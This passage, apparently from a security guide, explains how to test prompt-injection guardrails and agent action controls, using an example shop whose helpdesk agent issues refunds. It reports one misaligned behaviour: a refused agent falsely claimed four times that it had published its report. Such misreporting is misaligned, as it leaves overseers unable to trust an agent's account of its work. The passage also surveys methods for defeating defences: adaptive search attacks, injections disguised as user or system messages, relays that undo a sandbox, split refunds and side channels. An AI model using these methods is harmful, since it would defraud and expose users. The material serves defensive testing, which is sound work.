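Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task. A model's security knowledge might lead it to refuse an obviously malicious instruction even though it would follow other planted instructions. Testing with harmless goals reveals that weakness. Harmless steps can also add up to real damage. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals amounts to a ransomware attack. But the shop can't use results from harmless goals to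 estimate how often it would lose money, so its own scenarios have to involve refunds.

### Testing controls alone and together

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies run them as parts of larger systems. The shop's claim is about the whole system, so the claim passes or fails on the run with both controls on. Three other runs show what each control contributes: one with no controls, one with only the guardrail and one with only the gate. Without the no-controls run, the shop might credit the guardrail with stopping attacks that the model would have ignored anyway. If the shop tested only the full system, a strict gate could hide a useless guardrail until someone relaxed the gate's rules.

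Testing each control separately can't replace testing them together. Suppose that, on a fixed set of attack emails, the guardrail alone fails to prevent 20% of the thefts and the gate alone fails to prevent 10%. Together they would fail to prevent 2% if their failures were unrelated, but 10% if every email that defeats the gate also defeats the guardrail. An adaptive attacker looks for emails that defeat both, as the EchoLeak researchers did with Microsoft's chain of controls.

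### How strong the attacker should be

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but they wouldn't call a defence secure on those grounds if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. Athalye and colleagues took the same view of image defences, arguing that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust. Researchers who take this view also assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, since staff leave, vendors publish manuals and attackers probe. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that doesn't show whether the defence will withstand later attacks.

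Others want the test to match the attackers an organisation is likely to face. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, cite ample evidence that real attackers use simple tactics. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) weighs the cost of a robust model against the likely rate and cost of attacks, and concludes that the expense isn't justified for some kinds of attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow from older security research the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system. They think defenders should aim to make attacks take too much effort for realistic attackers. In their example, a test that allows ten attempts gives the same score to a model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and one that complies only on the tenth.

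If every guardrail fails against an unlimited attacker, testing against one doesn't help a buyer choose between them. But the argument for testing against likely attackers depends on knowing who they are, and there is little evidence about that. The two 2023 works appeared before most companies had agents that could spend money, and programs have since automated much of the work of attacking. The attackers in the Talos logs also used simple methods, but those methods were working for them.

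The two sides disagree mainly about whether the attacker's cost stays high after the first success. A thief who stands to gain $80 from one refund won't spend $5,000 to get it. But if the email that works can be reused on a thousand orders, or sold to other thieves, the same $5,000 is a good investment. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) accounts for reuse by estimating how much an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak that works on at least a set share of the requests in a subject area. Where no candidate worked that widely, it reports a lower limit on that spending, in some cases more than $14,200 at 95% confidence.

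### Reporting success against budget

A tester can serve both sides by recording which attempt first succeeded in each scenario. One test then gives the attack success rate for any number of attempts up to the maximum. The invented results below are for two guardrails that the shop might consider.

| Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios lost with guardrail A | Scenarios lost with guardrail B |
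|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0% |
| 100 | 3% | 2% |
| 500 | 4% | 12% |

Only A meets the shop's claim. Someone who expects attackers to give up after ten emails would still choose B from the same table. *Fair ASR* re-evaluated 11 jailbreak attacks and found that their ranking also changed with the budget.

*TRACE* (2026) reduces such results to one number by dividing the attacker's average effort per scenario by the success rate. With A, the attacker succeeds in only 4% of scenarios and so uses an average of about 484 attempts on each, or roughly 12,000 per success, compared with about 4,000 for B. Dividing either figure by the same figure for the unprotected agent shows how much the guardrail increases the effort a successful attack takes. The number is convenient for ranking products, but it hides B's advantage at small budgets.

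Ehghaghi and colleagues plot attack success against computation instead of the number of attempts. A simple template-based attack succeeded within ten queries 99% of the time against a small model and 94% of the time against a larger one from the same family, but it needed 2.8 times as much computation to reach 50% success on the larger model. Their measure includes the target's own computation, so a larger model can look harder to break partly because running it takes more computation.

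The slope at the end of the curve also matters. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) proposes that a strong defence should show only a small rise in successful attacks when the attacker's budget grows a great deal. A does well by that standard, since five times as many attempts raise its losses by only one percentage point. Gemini 4 Argon does worse, since its losses in Kurakin and colleagues' test rose from 13% to 34% when the budget little more than doubled. If a curve is still climbing when the test stops, the shop has no basis for a claim about larger budgets.

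## Testing guardrails that screen text

The shop's claim is now precise enough to test, starting with its email guardrail. The tester measures false alarms on real email, then runs a static test. Next, a program and human testers search for emails that get past the guardrail. Finally, someone checks by hand whether the attacks that seemed to succeed really did. The stages that take the least work come first, because a guardrail that blocks too many customers has failed even if it could resist an expert.

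### False alarms on real traffic

The shop can run the guardrail in a recording mode that scores every email but blocks none. The shop receives about 14,000 genuine emails a week, so its 0.5% limit allows 70 false alarms in that time. Staff have to read the flagged emails, because some may be real attacks. If too many are genuine emails, the shop can try a more lenient threshold on the recorded scores. It then keeps that threshold for every later stage.

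The result applies to that week's mix of email, and a week in June won't include many of the refund requests that follow Christmas. The result also reveals little about attacks, since nobody has read the thousands of emails that the guardrail would have let through.

Published figures are a poor substitute for this measurement. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's own comparison of detectors, found that competitors mostly published recall, the share of attacks a detector catches, and F1, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct. They published false alarm rates least often. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, measured false alarms, but on a public set of prompts. It found no guardrail that was best on every measure. When it averaged five measures, including delay and memory use, Prompt-Guard scored highest even though its detection looked weak. The shop shouldn't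 choose by such an average, because it gains nothing from a fast guardrail that misses attacks.

A guardrail can also achieve a low false alarm rate by flagging almost nothing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models that anyone can download. The LlamaGuard models among them classified 97–99% of harmless prompts correctly but caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones.

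### Static tests and unseen prompts

A static test is a convenient way to compare products or versions. A poor result is decisive, but a good one is much weaker evidence because the developers may have trained the guardrail on the same attacks. *Gate AI* considers it almost certain that any modern detector built on a language model, including its own, was trained on the best-known public collections of prompt injections.

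Young tried to measure this effect. Of his 1,445 prompts, 145 were new and the rest came from public collections. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training. But many of his new prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research tasks, so they may also have been harder to classify, and his results don't separate the two effects.

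Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and an NVIDIA model sometimes responded to a jailbreak by writing the harmful content instead of giving a verdict. Many guardrails are themselves language models, so a tester should check that each response is a verdict.

The test set also has to contain the kind of attack the guardrail is meant to catch. *GuardNet* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, reports that a prompt injection detector from the security company Protect AI got a perfect F1 score of 1 on a set that overlapped with public data, but 0 on 200 prompts it hadn't seen. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. However, the second set contained plain harmful requests, which an injection detector has little reason to flag, so the score of 0 may show only that the detector was built for a different task.

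Static results also show why the shop needs a run with no controls. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran this baseline for *AttriGuard* on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office tasks such as email, chat and travel booking. An undefended Gemini 2.5 model carried out the attacker's task in 1.5% of cases when the injection used one well-known template, but in 33% when it posed as a message from the user. With PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, the rates were 1.4% and 19.8%. Without the baseline, a tester who used only the well-known template might have credited PromptGuard with resistance that came almost entirely from the model. He, Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models on that template.

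*PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, found that defences that did well on one benchmark often failed on others. The shop should therefore write some of its own attack emails, aimed at getting refunds, and not share them with the vendor.

### Automated adaptive search

An adaptive search is a loop. A program proposes several attacks, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the most promising ones and revises them for the next round. Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack that all follow this pattern:

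- Gradient attacks use the target model's internal parameters to calculate which words to change. The researchers found these unreliable on text and used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning attacks train the attacking model itself, so that it becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. The attacker had five tries in each session and 32 sessions for each sample.
- Search attacks keep a varied pool of the best attempts and ask a language model to improve on them. A second model grades each result from 1 to 10, and the program can make up to 800 queries in each scenario.
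- Human attackers do the same thing with their own judgement.

The score has to reward partial progress, or the program would be searching almost at random.

Even with a good score, an attacker's progress can be sudden. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had a program try to extract secrets from a chatbot's system prompt, using ten attacks per round. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. After 25 rounds, no defended version of the chatbot had revealed all its secrets. Input screening then failed at round 39 and written security rules at round 49, while three other defences failed at rounds 84, 247 and 277. In each case the score stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped. The shop's budget of 500 attempts would have lasted 50 rounds, enough to break two of those five defences.

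A longer search isn't always the best use of a budget. Most of the searches that Nasr and colleagues ran stopped improving after 100–200 queries, and results varied a lot between runs. They expect several fresh starts to find more than a single long run would, but a tester can split the budget between the two approaches.

If a search program finds no gap in a guardrail, that proves only that this program, with this budget, didn't find one. Nasr and colleagues say the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

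Some researchers use the word "adaptive" for much weaker tests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports two adaptive attacks on its own defence. One added well-known injection patterns to existing jailbreaks. The other replaced words with synonyms to make prompts look less like the known jailbreaks in the defence's database, but the overall detection rate went up. An attacker who could observe the overall verdict would have discarded those revisions and tried something else.

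### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran the broadest adaptive test so far, which they released in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. The defences fall into four groups, and only some are guardrails, meaning separate checks on text.

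Three of the defences rely on prompts. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these two, Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1% for a static attack and about 95% or more for their search attack. The 1% is for Spotlighting on a model already trained against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same static attack succeeded in 28% of scenarios against Spotlighting and 21% against Prompt Sandwiching. The third defence, RPO, adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks. An attack using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time, and a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time.

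Another three defenses train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ, which targets injections, both failed in every case. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, an injection-resistant version of Meta's Llama 3.3, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The attacks on these three defenses often imitated system-level instructions.

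Four of the defences classify text as safe or unsafe: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's commercial product Model Armor. The last two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. The attackers redirected the protected model to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, harmless request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the outside text as the cause.

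The table shows results for the seven defences tested on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded, and the last column counts only those scenarios.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
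| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

A static test and an undefended baseline would have been enough to show that some of these products were weak. Model Armor reduced the success rate of a standard static attack from 30% to 28%, and PromptGuard reduced it to 26%. PIGuard and MELON stopped every static attack, so only the adaptive test revealed their weakness.

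PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that detectors would resist attacks even this well if their owners reduced false alarms to an acceptable level. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a detector that flagged them would also flag many genuine ones.

The underlying model also affects the results. GPT-5 Mini with no defence withstood every static attack, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. Adding PIGuard reduced the success rate to 49%. The rate was 81% with Protect AI's detector, though the increase probably reflects variation between runs more than any harm from the detector.

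Other groups have found the same pattern with different attacks. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed eight defences, and their attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compared the best static attack on each defence with the best adaptive one. On a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the strongest defences in the static test, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. These rates are lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, so the success rate depends on the attacker and the model.

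Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because most of their attacks could not have worked against these defences. Narisetty and colleagues say it is not yet known whether controls on an agent's actions withstand an equally strong attack.

### Human testers and coding assistants

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They beat every challenge, and their successful attacks included 265 on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON.

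The researchers could compare people with the search program in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison is uneven, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the program had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program succeeded in more than the other two did. The shop would therefore do better to hire several testers with different backgrounds than to rely on one expert.

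The share of submissions that succeed is a misleading measure of how well a guardrail held up against human attackers. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The guardrail is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, so someone who found a working injection had a reason to submit many trimmed versions of it, which would raise the success rate. The share of scenarios lost avoids this problem because each scenario counts only once.

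A coding assistant can do some of an expert's work. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, used assistants such as Claude Code to read the source code of three defences (Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT), find their hidden prompts and assumptions, and write attacks tailored to them. The paper reports that the assistants raised attack success rates "by up to 50–60%", which could mean percentage points or a relative increase. This method simulates an attacker who knows the design, at low cost. It works better for vendors and for users of open-source guardrails than for customers of a closed product, who can't give the assistant the source code.

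Nasr and colleagues also advise a defence's designers to spend time trying to break it by hand, since the designers often know best where it is weak. The researchers want companies to give human testers full details of the defences in place.

### Checking the successes by hand

A search may test thousands of attacks, so a program has to grade them. The grader is often another language model, which can also be fooled. Occasional grading mistakes would do little harm in a static test, but they can dominate the results of an adaptive search, because the search favors any text that scores highly, including failed attacks that the grader mistakes for successes.

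Nasr and colleagues saw this happen with StruQ, where the attacker had to make the model print a particular phrase. The attacking program earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. That score did not measure how well the defence worked. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring. The competition's automatic check also misjudged some submissions, and human judges decided the appeals.

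Graders can also miss successful attacks. In the test by Deep and colleagues, the only defence that held on its own was an output filter, a guardrail that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt. The grader recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the filter, including runs that combined it with other defences. But the grader, like the filter, looked for exact copies of the secrets and the surrounding text, so both could have missed a secret that the model gave away in altered form. The result is useful, but it shows only that the filter stops exact copies.

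The grader's scale also matters. Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Yet when they combined all the defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything. The worst scored 0.10, and a single complete secret would have scored 0.30, so the combination leaked fragments of text but no complete secret that the grader could recognise.

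A tester should read every reported success, confirm the harm in the test system and run the attack again. The tester should also read a random sample of the reported failures to see whether the grader misses real successes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) claim in *SelfGrader* that their guardrail is robust to adaptive attacks, but they assume in their attack model that the judge of success is reliable. Readers of such claims should look for evidence that somebody checked the judge's reliability.

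Checking by hand can also reveal successes that a guardrail doesn't deserve credit for. Protect AI's detector sometimes misclassified the data that the attacker was trying to steal as an attack and removed it, which made the theft impossible. Nasr and colleagues excluded those scenarios from the detector's results.

### Whether the attackers had too much help

The search program received each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. Few criminals would get this feedback from a live system, though they might get it from a copy of the product. The human participants beat every challenge with less information. They could watch the agent, but the organisers didn't tell them whether a defence was present.

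Most successful attacks needed far fewer queries than the seemingly generous budget of 800. Against the detectors protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median ranged from 21 queries for PromptGuard to 46 for PIGuard. A limit of 100 would have stopped some attacks without changing the overall result. The size of the budget is a stronger objection for GPT-5 Mini, where the medians for the four detectors were between 45 and 82.

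A third advantage, which may matter more, is that the program had access to the exact task the user had given the agent and could rehearse against it. He and colleagues describe a realistic attacker as someone who knows neither the task nor the defence and can't observe the agent at work. That is a fair description of a stranger attacking someone's personal assistant. It fits the shop less well, because anyone can guess that a helpdesk agent reads emails about refunds, and the agent's replies go back to the sender.

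Nasr and colleagues see some value in detectors, which they say are easy to install and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Many of the attackers in the Talos logs were unsophisticated, so this protection could be worth paying for. But the claim still needs testing, because two of the four detectors stopped hardly any of the static attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Defences with low reported rates

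Some later defences have much better reported results against adaptive attacks. The most detailed case is AttriGuard, by He and colleagues. It falls between a guardrail and an action control, because it allows or blocks tool calls but relies on language models to decide. When the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard rewrites the outside text to weaken any instructions in it and runs that step again. If the agent no longer proposes the call, AttriGuard treats the outside text as the cause and blocks the call.

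He and colleagues adapted the search attack of Nasr and colleagues, gave the attack program a description of AttriGuard, and allowed it 200 queries in each of 61 scenarios. The attack succeeded against AttriGuard in four scenarios (6.56%) on Gemini 2.5 and six (9.84%) on Llama 3.3. On Gemini, the same attack succeeded in 52% of scenarios against PIGuard and 82% against MELON. Raising the limit to 500 queries increased the success rates against PIGuard and MELON but not against AttriGuard.

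These results are encouraging, but the attacker seems to have been weaker than the original. It succeeded against MetaSecAlign in only 24.59% of scenarios, compared with 96% for Nasr and colleagues. The smaller budget can't explain the gap, because half of the original attacker's successes took 37 queries or fewer. The two teams used different selections of AgentDojo scenarios, which may account for part of it.

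He and colleagues also ran AttriGuard at a stricter setting in the adaptive test than in their main tests of ordinary work, so the headline figures for security and usefulness come from different configurations. In a separate experiment, the stricter setting slightly reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 70.6% to 67.7%.

All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a certain website. The attacker could present the site as a source of further information, so visiting it looked like part of the user's task. This matters for the shop because a fraudulent refund closely resembles the agent's normal work. AttriGuard also excludes cases where the user has authorised outside text to determine the action completely. A helpdesk agent that acts on customers' emails may often be in that position.

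AttriGuard's figures come from its designers, and outsiders who retest a defense have often found much higher attack success rates. This happened with MetaSecAlign and also with JBShield, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity and had a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack around its detection rule that succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. They then proposed a replacement, and their own best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

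Researchers in this field often break an older defence and report a low attack success rate against a new one in the same paper. They have an obvious reason to try harder against the old defence, which makes the low rates less reliable. The breaks are still valid, since a working attack is proof whoever finds it. The 7% for Derya and Sunar's replacement needs an outside test as much as JBShield's 0% did.

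### Independent tests of commercial guardrails

Few independent public tests of commercial guardrails exist, and fewer use adaptive attacks. The best evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues' work on Model Armor and Protect AI's detector. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells Model Armor, so they had no commercial reason to make it look bad.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails with prompts that break safety rules drawn from laws and company policies. On the part based on the EU's AI Act, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 0.002 on average, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails 0.283, and the open-source tool LLM Guard 0.508, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These scores measure how well each tool's definition of harm matched the benchmark's. They don't measure resistance to prompt injection or to attackers who revise their attacks.

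Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026), a directory last updated in November 2026, lists 17 products and marks every one "Lab: pending". This suggests that Agent Security Index has not yet tested any of them, though others may have. According to the directory, LLM Guard's developers stopped maintaining it in July 2026, so the tool with the best of the three scores above no longer receives updates.

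Individual researchers do some of this testing. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic relies on auto mode to protect users from prompt injection and had recently made it the default. Rehberger claims that his attack works 80% of the time. That figure is for a single attack, which a customer could repeat on their own installation to see whether it still works.

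## Testing controls on what an agent can do

An action control has to work even after an attacker has deceived the model, so a tester can skip the deception. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt any action. A tester can do the same by writing tool calls by hand and sending them straight to the control. At the shop, the tester would submit a refund to a stranger's account as if the helpdesk agent had proposed it. These tests need few resources, and a control with fixed rules returns the same result each time for the same call. Later tests with a live agent show which harmful calls an attacker can actually cause and how much ordinary work the agent still finishes.

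### How the controls limit harm

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy gate of the same name. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. When the agent proposes a call, the gate checks first for a rule that forbids it, then for one that allows it, and blocks the call if no rule matches. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise some emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. One email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, and the agent tries to comply. No rule allows it to send email, so the gate blocks the call and returns an error, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

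Sandboxes and network filters act later than gates, when a program tries to open a file or a connection. A gate receives the name of a file, whereas a sandbox controls the file the program reaches. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested this difference with an alias, a second name that leads to a protected file. A gate that checked names let the agent overwrite the file, but a sandbox that made the file read-only blocked the change.

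Information-flow labels record where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. If an agent copied an account number from an email into a refund request, the number would keep its "untrusted" label, and the control could therefore refuse the refund. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that labels are difficult to track because a language model mixes all its inputs, so it is hard to tell which of them a given output came from. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design described in *CaMeLoT* (2026), avoids this problem by using two models. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program without reading any outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and returns structured values, such as a client's name. Conventional software then runs the program, tracks the labels and checks a policy before each tool call.

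A tester can test all these controls against the three requirements for a reference monitor, which must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *Composable Trust for Language Models* that a written instruction telling the model what it may do meets none of these requirements, since later text can override it. The requirements don't cover lost work, so the tester has to measure that separately.

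### Does every route pass through the control?

The tester lists every way the agent could cause the harm, and tries each one with a harmless call that the rules forbid. For the shop, the obvious route is the refund tool, but the agent might also be able to issue store credit, open the payment company's website in a browser, or edit the bank details on a customer's account. If it can edit those details, a rule that allows refunds only to "the account on file" won't stop a theft, because an attacker can have the agent change the file first.

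Progent can run as a proxy, which requires no change to the agent, but Shi and colleagues warn that the proxy doesn't cover tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools by adding a version of Progent to the agent's code.

New routes also appear when someone tries to restore work a control has blocked. Singh and Srinivasa gave a coding agent tasks that sometimes required uploading a report. Their sandbox had no network access, so they added a relay outside it to send any request the gate had approved. The table shows the results of their larger experiment.

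| Controls | Attack runs that caused harm (of 36) | Ordinary runs completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| Policy gate | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 12 |
| Gate, sandbox and relay | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a check for secrets | 2 | 24 |

All twelve ordinary runs that failed in the sandbox needed the network. The relay let them succeed but also sent out secrets, because the gate checked only where a request was going, as Cowork's network filter had. The check for secrets refused any request containing a complete line from the secrets file. It had stopped every leak in a smaller pilot, but in this experiment the agent sent a secret without the label before it in the file, and the check missed it.

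These results show that adding a relay can undo a sandbox's protection even when every component works as designed. They aren't enough to estimate how often such leaks happen elsewhere, because the counts are small, they come from one model that ran each task twice, and no attacker adapted to the controls.

### Does the system stop safely when the control fails?

Next, the tester breaks the control on purpose. At the shop, the tester might stop the gate's process, delay its response beyond the time limit, send it a malformed call, or damage its rules file. For each fault, the tester would submit a forbidden refund and check that no money moves. The tester should also try to edit the rules or switch off the gate using only the agent's access rights.

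Anthropic describes a weakness of this kind in Claude Code. A process outside the sandbox controls whether each command runs inside it, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can let a command run outside. The first version of Cowork ran the agent inside a virtual machine, and no component could make such exceptions. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. A tester of the new design would stop the virtual machine and check that the agent can still talk to the user but can't run code anywhere else.

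A control can also block a tool call because of an error, which a test may count as a correct decision. In another experiment, Singh and Srinivasa used a product that asks a language model to judge doubtful tool calls. Of the 18 calls sent to this judge, 12 got no verdict because the judge reached its output limit before finishing. All 18 were still blocked because the product was set to block on errors, but with the opposite setting, those 12 would have gone ahead. Someone who counted only blocked calls would have credited the judge with 18 correct decisions when it had made six. When the researchers replayed the calls with a higher limit, the judge blocked all 18.

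The agent's account of what happened isn't reliable either. In a related experiment, the agent was refused four times and claimed each time that it had published its report. The helpdesk agent could likewise tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the gate has refused it, so the tester should read the agent's replies as well as the payment records.

### Can an attacker do harm with permitted actions alone?

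The tester reads the control's rules and looks for the most harmful sequence of calls they allow. This is much easier if the control is small enough to verify, because one person can then read all the rules.

The shop's gate fails almost at once because its main rule only sets a maximum amount per refund. It would allow any smaller refund to any account, and an attacker could split a large refund into several small ones. *CaMeLoT* criticises CaMeL's policies for considering only the current call, and a gate with the same limitation can't distinguish a fifth refund from a first. To account for earlier calls, *ToolFence* (2026) adds a budget to each permission's list of allowed values, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* lets rules depend on earlier actions and approvals. ROPE, a defence described in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), allows a sensitive value only if it can be traced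 to the user, an authorised source or an authoritative record.

The shop could combine these ideas in a new rule:

The gate itself looks up the order. It allows a refund immediately if the money goes back to the card used for the purchase and the total refunded does not exceed what the customer paid. A refund to any other account waits until a staff member confirms that the account belongs to the customer.

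An email can still influence which order the agent looks up, but it can no longer determine where the money goes unless a person agrees. An attacker could still trigger unwanted refunds to the right cards, which the shop's claim doesn't cover. The shop could go further and accept only accounts that customers registered while signed in to its website, but this would exclude people who bought as guests.

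Refunds are easy to control because a refund request has only a few fields, but free text is harder. Singh and Srinivasa tried a rule that allowed the agent to publish only a few exact messages. It blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break in a different notation. A second version, which standardised the formatting before checking the message, blocked the attacks and allowed the legitimate uploads. But the researchers designed this version after seeing those failures, and it works only for one fixed message.

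Information can also leak without any forbidden data leaving the system. Suppose a program contacts a website only if a bank balance exceeds $10,000. Whoever runs the website learns something about the balance, even though the request doesn't contain it. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks that get around its labels, one through an indirect dependency like this and one through errors that an attacker can trigger. The designers concluded that CaMeL "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) discusses a later criticism that CaMeL can leak more information each time it retries after a failure. The paper's version of CaMeL for several cooperating agents also lets untrusted data choose between branches of the approved plan. These leaks matter little for the shop's refunds, but they could undermine a separate claim that the agent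 never reveals a customer's address.

### Does a model write or widen the rules?

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand. Progent can instead have a language model draft the rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then compares the new rules with the old ones. The new rules take effect immediately unless they would allow any call that the old ones blocked, in which case someone has to approve them. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of the revisions needed approval.

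Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having Progent automatically approve every widening of the agent's permissions. The result therefore depended on the judgement of the model that drafted the rules, not on Progent's guarantee that permissions never widen without approval. The rate was 2.5% when they kept the first set of rules throughout, and zero with a human reviewer, whom they assumed to be alert to security risks.

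*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) compares policies fixed in advance with policies chosen by a model. Adaptive attacks never succeeded against the fixed policies. They succeeded against the model-chosen policies in about 10% of banking scenarios, but never in the three other sets of tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe repeated part of the Progent evaluation and attacked the drafting model. They injected text that presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the model would add it to the rules. The table gives averages over three runs.

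| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, attack aimed at its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success: Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success: email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success: mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed: mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent reduced attack success about sixfold, and the new attack did no better on average than the standard one. The email and calendar tasks don't test Progent, since the undefended agent ignored those attacks too. Leaving them out raises the average attack success rates, but the reduction is still about sixfold.

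The new attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to follow it, but they don't report testing the same text on an undefended agent, which would have checked this. They call the attack adaptive because they designed it for Progent, but they used a single handwritten template and didn't revise it after failures. They also used one small open model, both as the agent and to draft the rules, with only eight user tasks per application. The work hasn't been peer-reviewed, and LaunchSafe develops security tools of this kind. The experiment is still valuable as an outside check on Progent, and its authors state most of these limits.

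The shop has another reason to write its rules by hand. Shi and colleagues assume the user's request is honest, so a model can safely draft rules from it. At the helpdesk, the request arrives in a customer's email, which may itself be the attack. A model drafting rules from a fraudulent email could approve the thief's account before the agent does anything.

### How much useful work is lost?

In the LaunchSafe test, Progent cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. CaMeL's published drawbacks are smaller. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

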